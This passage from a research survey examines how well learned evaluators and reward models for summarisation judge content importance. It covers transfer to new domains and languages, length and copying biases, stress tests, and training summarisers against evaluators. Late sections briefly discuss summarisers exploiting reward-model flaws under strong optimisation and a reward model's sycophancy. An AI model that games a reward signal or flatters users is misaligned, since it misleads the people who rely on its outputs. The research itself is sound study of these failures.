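The other outputs also transferred imperfectly. On Stiennon and colleagues' ratings of news summaries, the coherence output had a correlation of 0.26 with coherence, while the relevance output had a correlation of 0.63 with it. The coherence output's correlation with coverage was −0.23, so it tended to give higher scores to systems with lower coverage ratings.

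REALSumm also includes different systems, so these results do not fully isolate the effect of the rating question. Some of the drop may occur because COMES can no longer identify which system wrote each summary, which would still count against it as a judge of content. A larger and more varied training set might help, but the COMES results show that an evaluator can predict one set of relevance ratings well and still be a mediocre guide to which facts a system includes.

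### A new domain

The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues transferred much better. Although it was trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries, it agreed with labellers on 66.5% of news pairs, almost exactly as often as labellers agreed with each other. The test was demanding in one respect, because the same summarisation model wrote both summaries in each pair and the reward model could not raise its agreement by telling systems apart.

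Length may explain part of the result, because always choosing the longer summary gives 62.4% agreement on news. But on pairs judged by several labellers, the reward model matched the majority choice 80% of the time, while choosing the longer summary matched it only 57.5% of the time. This suggests that the reward model had learned more than a preference for length, though the gap is uncertain because there seem to have been only about 40 such pairs.

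COMES was trained on news and tested on Reddit, the reverse of the reward model, and was less successful. With a reference summary, the correlation between COMES's scores and coverage ratings was 0.63, about the same as ROUGE's and below COMET's 0.76. The figures for COMES and the reward model can't be compared directly because the two tests measure different things. But the reward model may have generalized better because it was trained on tens of thousands of posts on many subjects, while COMES was trained on 100 news articles.

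Neither test involves a large change in what readers want from a summary. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, argue that most benchmarks apply the same criteria to every kind of text, although the content that belongs in a summary varies between them. They studied human summaries in five domains, and details that people had labelled in a sixth, to find which types of information recur. The table shows some of these types.

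| Type of text | Some of the content a summary should include |
|---|---|
| News | Main topic, immediate impact, official statements |
| Medical research | Findings, experiments, treatments |
| Meetings | Decisions, proposals, opinions |
| Booking conversations | User requests, prices, times |
| Interviews | Main arguments, supporting examples, conclusions |

For example, a train's departure time may be the one thing a reader needs from a booking conversation, while a summary of a news report about the railway could often leave out that kind of detail. An evaluator trained on news could therefore give the time too little weight, even if it handled the conversation's vocabulary correctly. Unfamiliar vocabulary is a separate problem, which more training text could fix without any new judgements of importance.

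To build their benchmark, Min and colleagues had GPT-4o extract candidate facts from 150 documents and keep those that belonged to the right categories. Three language models then voted on each fact. Crowd workers, who saw a language model's suggestion, judged which facts each summary contained. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 for news and 0.77 to 0.84 for the other domains. The lists of facts come closer to capturing what matters in a domain than a general question about quality does, but they are not definitive, because language models chose the facts and each fact counts equally.

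Min and colleagues used the benchmark to test prompted language models rather than evaluators trained on ratings, so direct evidence about trained evaluators is thin for dialogue and medical summaries. It is also limited for summaries of several documents, because most reassessments of metrics have used single-document summaries, as Ridenour, Agrawal and Olabisi (2022) observe in *Assessing Inter-metric Correlation for Multi-document Summarization Evaluation*. Summaries of opinions add the difficulty that Louis and Nenkova expected for word counts, because articles that disagree repeat little.

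Long documents create a more basic problem because the language model inside COMES has the same 512-token limit as BERT. Even among SummEval's short news articles, only 48% fit completely, though COMES could process 92% of an article on average. It would process about 10% of a 5,000-token report. An evaluator with this limit cannot detect whether a summary omits something important from the rest.

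Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, cite earlier work reporting that trained metrics usually transfer poorly to new tasks and often cannot handle long texts. They compare metrics that were not trained on ratings of summaries, but their results show how much the relation between writing and content can change with the domain. The figures are system-level Spearman correlations with human relevance ratings. The last two columns each cover 12 systems and 18 documents.

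| Metric | News (SummEval) | Scientific papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| GRUEN, a measure of writing quality | 0.59 | 0.32 | −0.37 |
| Weighted word overlap with the source | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

GRUEN assesses features such as grammar, repetition and structure. On news it predicted relevance as well as ROUGE-1 did, although it is not designed to measure relevance. On government reports the relation disappeared and may even have reversed, with a correlation of −0.37. That could easily be chance, because with 12 systems a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.59 in either direction to be clearly different from zero. Even so, an evaluator that had learned from news ratings that well-written summaries are relevant would get little help from that pattern on these reports.

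Gigant and colleagues' own metric, in the last row, was steadier. It gives more weight to words and phrases that are distinctive of the source, then scores the summary by how many of them it contains, with a penalty for length. Like the older frequency measures, it has a built-in assumption about importance and needs no human ratings. Its results may somewhat overstate its performance because Gigant and colleagues considered the correlations on these datasets when they chose its settings.

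The choice of input can matter as much as the domain. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 metrics on seven datasets, including the same collections of scientific papers and government reports, but evaluated summaries without references. For government reports, BERTScore had a Kendall correlation of −0.46 with coverage. In the table above, where BERTScore compares summaries with human references, its Spearman correlation with relevance is 0.91. The different forms of correlation cannot explain the change of sign. Presumably, the people who wrote the references had already made many of the decisions about what to keep.

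Nguyen and colleagues also collected new ratings for 180 summaries of patents. SummaC, which checks whether the source implies the summary, had been one of the best metrics for news and scientific papers, but its scores had almost no relation to the ratings of patent summaries. On SummEval, a news dataset, even a readability formula based on sentence length and unfamiliar words had a correlation of 0.60 with relevance. Evidently, a metric can easily agree well with SummEval's ratings without judging content.

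The comparison dates from 2026, but most of its summaries come from much older systems, and the newest model used for the patent summaries is GPT-3.5. The comparison shows that the domain still matters a great deal for automatic metrics, but it does not show how trained evaluators handle current summaries of scientific papers, reports or patents.

### A new language

The broadest test of new languages uses the *SEAHORSE* evaluators, which Google trained on six languages in 2023. Google applied them without further training to mFACE, a collection of 31,500 rated summaries of BBC news articles in 45 languages. SEAHORSE also contains BBC articles, so the domain was not new. Five of the six training languages also appear in mFACE: English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese.

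The rating question also changed. mFACE's raters judged informativeness by answering whether the summary was a good summary of the article. No SEAHORSE question matches this exactly, so Google used the evaluator for conciseness. For comparison, it also trained an evaluator of the same size directly on mFACE ratings. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human answers.

| Quality and evaluator | Five shared languages | All mFACE languages |
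|---|---|---|
| Informativeness: SEAHORSE evaluator | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Informativeness: trained on mFACE | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Attribution: SEAHORSE evaluator | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Attribution: trained on mFACE | 0.51 | 0.52 |

In the shared languages, the SEAHORSE evaluator did slightly better on informativeness than the one trained on mFACE. Its correlation of 0.50 was close to the 0.52 it reached for conciseness on its own test data, so the new question and new raters lowered its correlation very little.

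The new languages are the more likely cause of the drop to 0.40, because the evaluator trained on mFACE stayed at 0.47. Given one summary that raters approved and one they rejected, the SEAHORSE evaluator scored the approved one higher 81% of the time in the shared languages and 74% of the time overall. The overall figures include the shared languages, so its results on the other languages alone were probably a little worse.

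The attribution evaluator, by contrast, was as accurate across all languages as in the shared ones, so the underlying language model could compare a summary with an article even in languages absent from the SEAHORSE ratings. Judging whether a summary was good apparently transferred less well. That judgement may include the importance of the content, but it may also include style, and a preference for a certain style could transfer poorly between languages even if the model judged content equally well in all of them.

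A smaller test gave worse results. Krubiński and Pecina tested COMET and COMES on 270 summaries in each of German, Spanish, Turkish, French and Russian, using reference-based coverage ratings that Koto and colleagues had collected. COMET's summary-level Pearson correlation with coverage ranged from 0.40 in French to 0.82 in German. The correlation for COMES's relevance output ranged from 0.15 to 0.44 and was lower than COMET's in every language.

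Krubiński and Pecina then translated the SummEval data into the five languages by machine and trained COMES on all of it. This version, also started from COMET, had correlations of 0.16 to 0.38. It was better than plain COMES in Spanish and French but worse in the other three languages. Translation adds training examples but no new judgements, so it can't make up for what the original ratings lack, and it may introduce errors. Even COMET did worse than ROUGE and BERTScore on these data, but the summaries came from only two systems, and Krubiński and Pecina consider the question open.

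The benchmark of Min and colleagues includes Chinese translations of its English documents, so models summarise the same content in both languages. Crowd workers judged that Llama 3.1's summaries contained 39% of the important facts in English but only 25% in Chinese, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's contained 55% and 54%. An evaluator that recognises good style in Chinese but not missing content could hide most of that difference between the two models.

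## Tests for length, copying and missing content

If a surface feature such as length predicts human ratings as well as an evaluator does, the evaluator's agreement with those ratings is no evidence that it judges anything beyond that feature, though it may. Controlled edits to summaries give more direct evidence, but the results apply only to the kind of edit tested.

### Copying and faithfulness scores

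In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) describe a test set in which every dialogue reply is either professional writing or ungrammatical nonsense. A simple grammar checker would agree very well with human ratings of these replies, but it would be useless if all the replies were grammatical.

Their definition generalises this example. Let H be the human score, F the evaluator's score and S a surface feature. S is a spurious correlate if it correlates with H in the usual evaluation data but not in a carefully constructed test set. F is spuriously correlated with S if two conditions hold:

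- F correlates highly with H in the usual data but not in the test set.
- F still correlates with S in the test set.

Durmus and colleagues examined two trained evaluators of faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports what the summary states. FactCC was trained on article sentences altered by a program, and DAE was trained on errors that people had marked in summaries. The main surface feature in the study was copied-span length, the average length of the passages a summary copies word for word from the article.

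On the SummEval data, FactCC's scores for individual summaries had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the experts' ratings but 0.59 with copied-span length. DAE's correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Copied-span length alone predicted the ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC.

These correlations don't prove that DAE and FactCC merely detect copying. Copied sentences are usually faithful, so even a perfect evaluator would probably favour them somewhat. The human ratings also contain random error, which lowers an evaluator's correlation with the ratings but not with span length. Still, the evaluators agree little with people after controlling for span length. If span length correlates with the ratings at 0.38, the partial correlation is about 0.15 for DAE and 0.18 for FactCC.

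Durmus and colleagues then checked how often each measure ranked two systems in the same order as the experts. They repeated this for a group of systems that copied relatively little but had faithfulness ratings above 4.5 out of 5. This group included the best systems of the time.

| Measure | All pairs of systems | Pairs within the faithful, low-copying group |
|---|---|---|
| Copying rate | 57% | 27% |
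| Copied-span length | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| FactCC, rebuilt on a newer language model | 78% | 28% |
| The same, trained to ignore copying | 85% | 59% |

The systems in the smaller group had similar ratings, which makes them harder to rank, but that alone would lower accuracy to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, not to 38%. In this group, the system that copied longer passages was more often the less faithful of the two, so an evaluator that favoured copying would tend to choose wrongly. The percentages are uncertain because the group contains only some of the 16 systems.

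The last row shows an attempted fix. Durmus and colleagues added a second component to predict copied-span length from the model's internal representation of the text. During training, they reversed this component's corrections before passing them back to the main model, which pushed the representation to contain less information about copying. The evaluator's correlation with span length fell to 0.28, and its accuracy in the difficult group was 59%, compared with 28% for the same model without this change. This is a large improvement, but 59% is still not much better than guessing.

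These results concern faithfulness, and the percentages are little evidence about importance. A summary that copies the sentence about who built the bridge is faithful but omits the closure, so copying should be a weaker guide to importance. Researchers can still use the same method to test relevance scores, by comparing them with length, copying and position and then examining systems for which these features are no longer a useful guide. The results also show that an evaluator trained on labels for a specific quality does not necessarily measure that quality.

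### Length and copying in a reward model's choices

Stiennon and colleagues published figures that allow a similar comparison for their reward model. They counted how often it chose the longer of two summaries and how often it chose the one that copied more. They measured copying as the share of a summary's word pairs that also appeared in the source in the same order.

On summaries from the original summariser, the larger reward model agreed with a labeller in 69.7% of pairs and chose the longer summary in 60.3%. Unlike FactCC and DAE, it therefore followed people more closely than the surface feature, which here is length. Individual labellers chose the longer summary in only 56.9% of pairs, so the reward model may seem to have exaggerated their preference for longer summaries.

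Labellers' mistakes could explain this difference, because random errors pull their choices towards an even split. Under the assumptions used earlier for the transfer tests, the correction is:

share of right answers that are longer = 0.5 + (labellers' share − 0.5) ÷ √(2 × agreement between labellers − 1)

For the original summariser, this is 0.5 + 0.069 ÷ √0.416, or about 61%. The table gives the same estimate for the other comparisons.

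| Choice and type of pair | Labellers | Labellers, corrected for mistakes | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer summary: Reddit, original summariser | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| Longer summary: Reddit, improved summariser | 56% | 63% | 60% |
| Longer summary: news | 62% | 71% | 65% |
| More copied summary: Reddit, original summariser | 56% | 60% | 58% |
| More copied summary: Reddit, improved summariser | 53% | 56% | 53% |
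| More copied summary: news | 50% | 49% | 52% |

On these estimates, the reward model's preference for length was about the same as that in the labellers' shared view, or slightly weaker. It also did not particularly favour copied text. This is reassuring about ordinary pairs, but longer summaries often contain more of the important content, so an evaluator could match these overall percentages and still make mistakes whenever the shorter summary is better.

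### Shared facts and shared topics

Another approach is to break a score down by what contributes to it. Deutsch and Roth (2021) did this for ROUGE and BERTScore in *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality of Summaries*. Both metrics pair words in the summary with words in the reference, and each pair adds to the score, so they could calculate how much of the total came from each kind of word.

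They give the example of a reference that reads "Federer beat Nadal yesterday". The summary "Nadal lost to Federer" reports the same result, while "Federer and Nadal's match was close" only shares its topic. Both summaries contain the two names and would get similar credit for them.

Deutsch and Roth counted a match as shared information only if a verb matched together with its subject, its object or both. They counted matches between single nouns, names, verbs and similar words as shared topic.

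| Share of the score that comes from | ROUGE-1, TAC 2008 | BERTScore, TAC 2008 | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | BERTScore, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic words | 70.6% | 57.9% | 75.0% | 59.2% |
| Function words, such as "the" | 54.6% | 32.4% | 48.4% | 28.7% |
| Shared information | 2.2% | 0.9% | 6.7% | 3.2% |

(The groups overlap, so the columns do not add up to 100%.)

The figures for shared information are probably too low. The method misses facts that do not depend on a verb, such as a journalist's nationality, and ROUGE cannot match "ran" with "sprinted". But even in the analysis of expert-marked phrases, shared facts accounted for only 25% of the score for ROUGE and 15% for BERTScore.

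ROUGE and BERTScore are not fitted to human ratings, but they have influenced evaluators that are, such as S³ and BLEURT. Training on ratings could correct their emphasis on topic, but only if raters often gave different scores to summaries that share a topic but differ in their facts.

Deutsch and Roth also examined QAEval, which turns each noun phrase in the reference into a question and checks whether a model can answer it from the summary. About 42% of its score came from phrases that expressed the same fact, well above the figures for ROUGE and BERTScore. But its correlation with pyramid scores, which measure content, was 0.57, no better than ROUGE-1's 0.59. This may be because its question-answering model makes mistakes.

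### Improvements that shorten a summary

For a more controlled test of their reward models, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing summaries with minimal edits. Other labellers then compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. The larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as people preferred it (84.1%).

The result was worse when the improvement made the summary shorter. The reward model then preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. An appendix to the paper has slightly different figures for what appears to be the same test, and breaks them down further:

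| Effect of the edit on length | People prefer the edit | Larger reward model | Smaller reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% | 86.8% |
| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 83.7% | 81.2% |

The averages imply that only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary, which is why the overall result looks so good. If half had, the larger reward model would have preferred the edited version about 78% of the time, and people about 82%.

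People also favoured the shortening edits less often, either because they liked length or because these edits improved the summaries less. But the difference between the two kinds of edit was 12 percentage points for people and 23 for each reward model. The larger model was more accurate overall but no less biased towards length.

Comparing the models' choices with summary length had not shown this problem. A preference for longer summaries often leads to the right choice in ordinary pairs, but in these pairs it favored the worse summary.

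Stiennon and colleagues also swapped the roles of people in summaries, changing "my boss shouted at me" to "I shouted at my boss", for example. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. Since the two versions contain almost the same words, its score must depend on more than vocabulary and length. Small corrections could also change the score. When a labeller replaced "loved" with "liked" in a summary about a girl's feelings, it rose by 0.82 points, enough to imply a 69% preference for the new version.

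These results are good evidence that the reward model is sensitive to meaning, but they do not show whether it judges importance. Reversing the roles makes a statement false without making its subject more or less important, so a model that checked only accuracy would pass. The labellers' edits could correct a fact, repair the grammar or add a missing point, and Stiennon and colleagues did not report these kinds of edit separately.

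Some artificial summaries exposed other weaknesses. The larger reward model scored a post's title above the same title repeated twice only 58% of the time. The smaller model did better on this test (85%), but it usually scored a human summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even though the posts came from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice. It had probably learned that good summaries of Reddit posts often end with such a question.

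Stiennon and colleagues also paired human summaries with sentences copied from the post. The larger model scored the human summary above the post's first two sentences 74% of the time, but above the first three only 56% of the time. The third sentence may have added useful content, or the model may have given a higher score simply because the text was longer.

The model preferred the human summary to three randomly chosen sentences 60% of the time. Random sentences are chosen without regard to importance, so they should rarely beat a good summary, although some of the human summaries were poor. The first three sentences of a post did only slightly better against the human summary than three random ones, so there is little sign that the model favours the opening. That may not hold for news, where the opening usually contains the main point and a preference for early sentences would be harder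 to detect. UniEval's warm-up task on opening sentences could encourage such a preference, but none of these tests measured it.

### Truncated, copied and unrelated summaries

Stress tests damage a summary so badly that its score ought to fall. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied such tests to a range of metrics, including UniEval and COMET for summaries and BLEURT for translations. A metric failed if its average score for the damaged texts was no lower than for the originals, or if more damage did not lower its score.

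The summarisation tests started with the CNN/DailyMail reference summaries and used ten other human summaries of each article as references. The table shows UniEval's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for several kinds of text submitted as a summary.

| Text submitted | Relevance | Consistency with the source | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summary | 0.781 | 0.859 | 0.897 | 0.919 |
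| The whole article | 0.869 | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.915 |
| Human summary of an unrelated article | 0.704 | 0.044 | 0.577 | 0.925 |
| A statement that the summary is coherent, consistent and relevant | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.903 | 0.959 |
| A statement that it is none of these | 0.862 | 0.611 | 0.859 | 0.919 |

The unrelated summary contains none of the article's important content, yet its relevance score was only 0.077 lower than that of the proper summary. UniEval's consistency score was close to zero for the same text, so the underlying model could detect the mismatch when it answered a different question. (He and colleagues describe the relevance score as using no reference, while UniEval's own documentation has it compare the summary with one. An unrelated summary should score poorly either way.)

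He et al. consider the high scores for a copied article less clear-cut, because copying does not strictly reduce any of the four qualities. However, Zhong et al. defined relevance as containing only the important information, so an entire article should score worse on relevance than a summary. Gigant et al. faced the same problem with their weighted word overlap, which would have given its highest score to the full document. They added a length penalty, which also improved the metric's agreement with human ratings of whole systems.

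UniEval gave statements about a summary's quality higher relevance scores than the human summary, although they contained no news, and it did so whether the statement was positive or negative. ROUGE-L gave the positive statement less than half the score of the human summary. UniEval can fail in this way and still correlate fairly well with SummEval ratings, because ordinary systems do not produce such texts. These failures matter more when a summariser is trained to raise the score, since training may lead it to produce unusual texts that score well.

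The most relevant stress test for missing content removed words from the end of each summary. UniEval's overall score, the reference-free version of COMET and some versions of BERTScore and ROUGE all failed it. When He et al. examined BERTScore, they found that as they cut more text, the summary matched less of the reference, but a larger share of the summary matched, and the two changes cancelled out in the combined score. They suspect that different people's summaries of an article agree more at the start than at the end. If so, cutting the end leaves the text most likely to match the reference, and the share that matches can rise without BERTScore identifying which content is important.

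COMET with references gave whole articles almost the same average score as the human summaries (−0.584 against −0.575). BLEURT did better in the tests on translations. When He and colleagues repeated the last four words of a translation 10 times, its BLEURT score fell from 0.716 to 0.666, though it rose to 0.689 with 30 repetitions. The translation test does not show whether BLEURT can judge content selection.

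In the earlier *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021), Sai, Dixit and colleagues designed 34 types of edit for six tasks, with each edit aimed at a particular quality. For summaries, they reordered sentences to disturb the flow, replaced nouns with pronouns to make references unclear, and changed words to introduce misinformation. They also made harmless edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, which should not change the score.

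Sai and colleagues asked people how much each edit should change the score. This makes the test fairer than one that only requires a drop, because a small fault deserves only a small penalty. For several types of edit, the score changes from the 25 metrics they tested did not match the human judgements. The summary edits described here test accuracy and presentation, but not whether one true fact matters more than another.

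Newer tests show similar problems with incomplete summaries. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) rebuilt summaries one sentence at a time, so scores should have risen with each addition. No reference-based metric reliably distinguished partial summaries from complete ones, and partial summaries sometimes scored higher. When the same content was expressed in more words, scores from BERTScore and all the word-overlap metrics fell steadily. The reward model's scores moved in the opposite direction as length increased, but in both cases the change was unrelated to content.

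An evaluator needs to distinguish important omissions, such as the bridge's closure, from minor ones, such as its builder, rather than penalise them all. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trained a model to represent texts while retaining nearly all their facts, then scored each summary by its similarity to the article. The score's correlation with SummEval's consistency ratings fell from 0.206 before this training to 0.020 afterwards. A good summary leaves out most of its source, and the model apparently treated these necessary omissions as faults.

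### Bias in general-purpose reward models

Most of the recent bias tests concern reward models for chatbots, not for summarisers. They are still relevant because both kinds of model are trained in similar ways, and the tests help to explain when a preference for length is a fault.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that part of the link between length and reward is legitimate. A 2025 study it cites found that scores rise with length when the extra words contain real information. Another, from 2026, found that the relation levels off beyond about 100 tokens, as one would expect if later words usually add less. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, people also rated longer news summaries higher, by 0.14 to 1.28 points per 100 characters on a seven-point scale, depending on the summariser.

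Removing all correlation with length could make an evaluator worse, because a longer summary is sometimes better. For example, a summary that reports a closure and how long the repairs should take is better than one that reports only the closure. An evaluator is at fault when it rewards extra words that add nothing, or scores a longer summary above a shorter one that has the more important facts.

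Correcting one bias can also leave another in place or strengthen it. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Sycophancy and length bias had nearly the same internal representation in a reward model, and a chatbot trained to exploit one also exploited the other. The repair by Durmus and colleagues carries a similar risk, because a model that can no longer rely on copying might rely on another surface feature they did not measure.

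*One Bias After Another* (2026) tried to remove sycophancy from five reward models by deleting the part of their internal representation that separated agreement with the user from disagreement. It then measured how often a model that had originally chosen the right answer switched to a wrong one suggested by the user. The deletion lowered this rate from 36.5% to 16.0% for one model on a set of varied questions, but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% for another on mathematics questions. Such corrections need testing on each kind of data, and a length correction in a summary evaluator probably does too.

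### Swapping an important fact for a trivial one

A direct test of importance would replace a heavily weighted content unit with a lightly weighted one and keep everything else as similar as possible. In the example below, from the bridge article, each version begins with "The council is closing the bridge", which has weight 4.

| Version | Second sentence | Weight of the added units | Words in the summary | Pyramid score |
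|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repairs will take two years. | 3 | 11 | 1.00 |
| B | A local firm built it. | 1 | 11 | 0.71 |
| C | It first opened in 1931. | 1 | 11 | 0.71 |
| D | It first opened in 1931, and a local firm built it. | 1 and 1 | 17 | 0.60 |

The main test compares A with B. Both are accurate, fluent and equally long, but A includes the more important fact. An evaluator that only counts words gives them the same score, while one that judges importance should prefer A. Comparing B with C is a control. Their added facts have the same weight, so the evaluator should not consistently prefer either kind of fact, and the typical difference between their scores shows how much wording alone can matter. Comparing A with D tests whether extra words can make up for less important facts.

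To build such a test, researchers would take these steps:

1. Ask at least four or five people to summarise each article, and calculate the weights from their summaries.
2. Choose two facts from the article that differ clearly in weight, and write a sentence of the same length for each.
3. Match how closely the two sentences copy the article, and put them in the same place in the summary.
4. Have people who have not read the article compare the two versions for fluency, and discard pairs with a clear difference.
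5. Record how often the evaluator gives the version with the more important fact a higher score.

The number of articles matters more than the number of swaps, because swaps from the same article are not independent. About 200 articles would usually be enough to distinguish a true preference rate of 60% from guessing. An evaluator that preferred A to B in 52% of those articles but D to A in 80% would have shown a strong response to length and no clear response to importance.

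The position of content in the article needs a separate test. A news story probably gives the duration of the repairs near the top and names the builder near the end, so an evaluator could prefer A only because its content appears earlier. If the evaluator takes the source as input, researchers could move the paragraph about the repairs to the end of the article and score the same two summaries again. If the evaluator no longer preferred A, position would be the likely explanation for its original choice.

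How often the article mentions each fact is harder to control for. An evaluator might prefer A only because the article mentions the repairs several times, and matching the number of mentions would rule this out. But in Peyrard's theory, prominence in the source is part of what makes information important, so matching it would also remove part of what the test is supposed to measure. Reporting results with and without this match would show how much they depend on the number of mentions.

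If an evaluator uses a reference, that reference needs to include both facts. Otherwise the evaluator could prefer A just because the writer of the reference mentioned the repairs. S³ would have great difficulty with this version of the test, because the reference would contain the facts from both sentences.

A poor result could also mean that the evaluator does not detect such small changes. This is unlikely for the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, which detected changes of only a few words in the role-reversal test. If that model failed the swap, it would more plausibly be because it is insensitive to the importance of content.

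The TAC competitions of 2008 and 2009 already provide some of the necessary data. They covered 92 sets of articles, each with four human summaries and content units marked by experts. This is fewer than 200 sets, but enough for a first test that could detect a strong preference.

None of the studies discussed here ran the swap on a learned evaluator. The closest is *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023), whose metric, MED-OMIT, lists the facts from a conversation with a patient, finds those that a summary leaves out, and weights each omission by its importance. In one example, the patient complains of fatigue, and the summary omits a low haemoglobin level and a trip to the mountains of Vermont. The haemoglobin level is very likely to help explain the fatigue, so omitting it is the more serious fault. These weights could be used to choose pairs of facts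 for a medical version of the swap, but the study uses them to score summaries and compares the results with ROUGE and BERTScore.

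## Training a summariser against the evaluator

Most tests of an evaluator use summaries from systems unconnected to it. Training a summariser to raise the evaluator's score is a harder test, because training finds high-scoring summaries, including any that the evaluator overrates.

Suppose an evaluator wrongly gives its highest score to any draft containing a certain stock phrase, and one draft in 1,000 contains it. In a test set of 1,000 summaries, this error would hardly affect the correlation with human ratings. But if a developer generates several drafts of each summary and keeps the highest-scoring one, the phrase will appear in 0.8% of the chosen summaries with 8 drafts, 6% with 64 and 40% with 512. A summariser trained to maximise the score could learn to use the phrase every time.

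A similar problem can affect how an evaluator judges importance. An evaluator may usually prefer summaries that mention the bridge's closure only because those summaries also tend to be longer and more coherent. It would rank existing systems well, but a summariser trained against it could raise its score by writing longer, smoother summaries that cover the bridge's history instead of its closure.

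### Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the summariser unchanged. The summariser writes N drafts, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning does change it. The summariser writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the summariser to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting away from the starting model:

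R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, π(y|x) is the probability that the summariser being trained writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. If training has made a summary 100 times as likely, the logarithm is 4.6 and, with β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.23 points. The penalty encourages varied output and discourages summaries unlike those the reward model was trained on.

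The average of this logarithm over the trained summariser's output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, called drift below. For best-of-N selection, Stiennon and colleagues calculate drift as log N − (N − 1)/N. The table compares some of their summarisers.

| Method | Drift from the starting model |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 1.2 |
| Best of 64 | 3.2 |
| Best of 512 | 5.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on an earlier reward model, β = 0.10 | 3.8 |
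| The same, β = 0.05 | 19.0 |
| Final summariser, 6.7 billion parameters, β = 0.05 | 14.0 |

The final summariser's average penalty for drift is 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 points, so its summaries have to score at least 0.7 points higher to offset the penalty. When the two methods had equal average rewards, labellers found their summaries about equally good, although reinforcement learning had drifted further.

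### Gains from learned rewards

Böhm and colleagues tested their reward model on CNN/DailyMail articles. In the better controlled of two comparisons, they trained the same summariser once on ROUGE and once on the learned reward. Three people rated both summaries of 20 articles on a three-point scale. Summaries trained on the learned reward averaged 2.20, compared with 1.75 for ROUGE, and were rated higher in 75% of cases, compared with 15% for ROUGE. Two of them were repetitive, compared with six for ROUGE.

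The other comparison used a summariser that only extracts sentences. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 on average. Two systems trained on ROUGE scored 2.27 and 1.66, but their designs also differed from the extractive summariser's. The lowest-rated system wrote the longest summaries, so length does not explain this ranking.

However, Böhm and colleagues added to the learned reward a bonus of 0.5 points for each of the article's first three sentences that the extracting summariser chose, and they set the size of the bonus by inspecting the results. News articles usually put their most important content first, so the bonus is a hand-made rule about importance. In the other comparison, they stopped the summariser from adding sentences once the summary reached 1.2 times the length of the reference, so it could gain little from any bias towards length in the reward.

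In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues separated the effect of fitting a reward to human ratings from the effect of the reward's components. Their reward combines ROUGE-L with two measures of how well a model can use the summary to answer questions whose answers are names and similar details in the article. They set the three weights by regression on human ratings of readability and relevance.

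They trained a summariser partly on reference summaries and partly on the reward. Three English speakers then rated its summaries of 50 other articles.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 37.4 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| With ROUGE-L as the reward | 41.6 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| With all three measures, equal weights | 38.3 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| With all three measures, learned weights | 37.9 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
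| Learned weights, plus practice on the test articles without references | 38.0 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human references | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

Training on ROUGE-L produced the highest ROUGE-L score but almost unreadable summaries, which often started well and then became meaningless. The question-answering measures improved relevance. Fitting the weights to human ratings restored readability but did not improve relevance, which was slightly but not significantly higher with equal weights. In this experiment, relevance improved because the researchers built in the idea that a good summary answers questions about its source. The human ratings mainly determined how much weight ROUGE received in the reward.

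Stiennon and colleagues report the largest gains for a reward model trained directly on human choices. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter summariser to the human references 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate references, 43% of the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser, the figure was about 65% after a correction for length, which lowered it by about five percentage points.

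Labellers also rated four qualities separately on a seven-point scale. Training on the reward model improved all four, and coverage the most. Labellers gave the larger summariser full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the same-sized model trained only by imitation and 23% for the reference summaries. Coverage had more room to improve than coherence, which was already high in every model. Still, coverage is the rating closest to importance, so its improvement is the best evidence that training on a learned evaluator can improve content selection.

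### What happens under stronger optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers on an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for drift. Labellers liked the summaries better at first, then less, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

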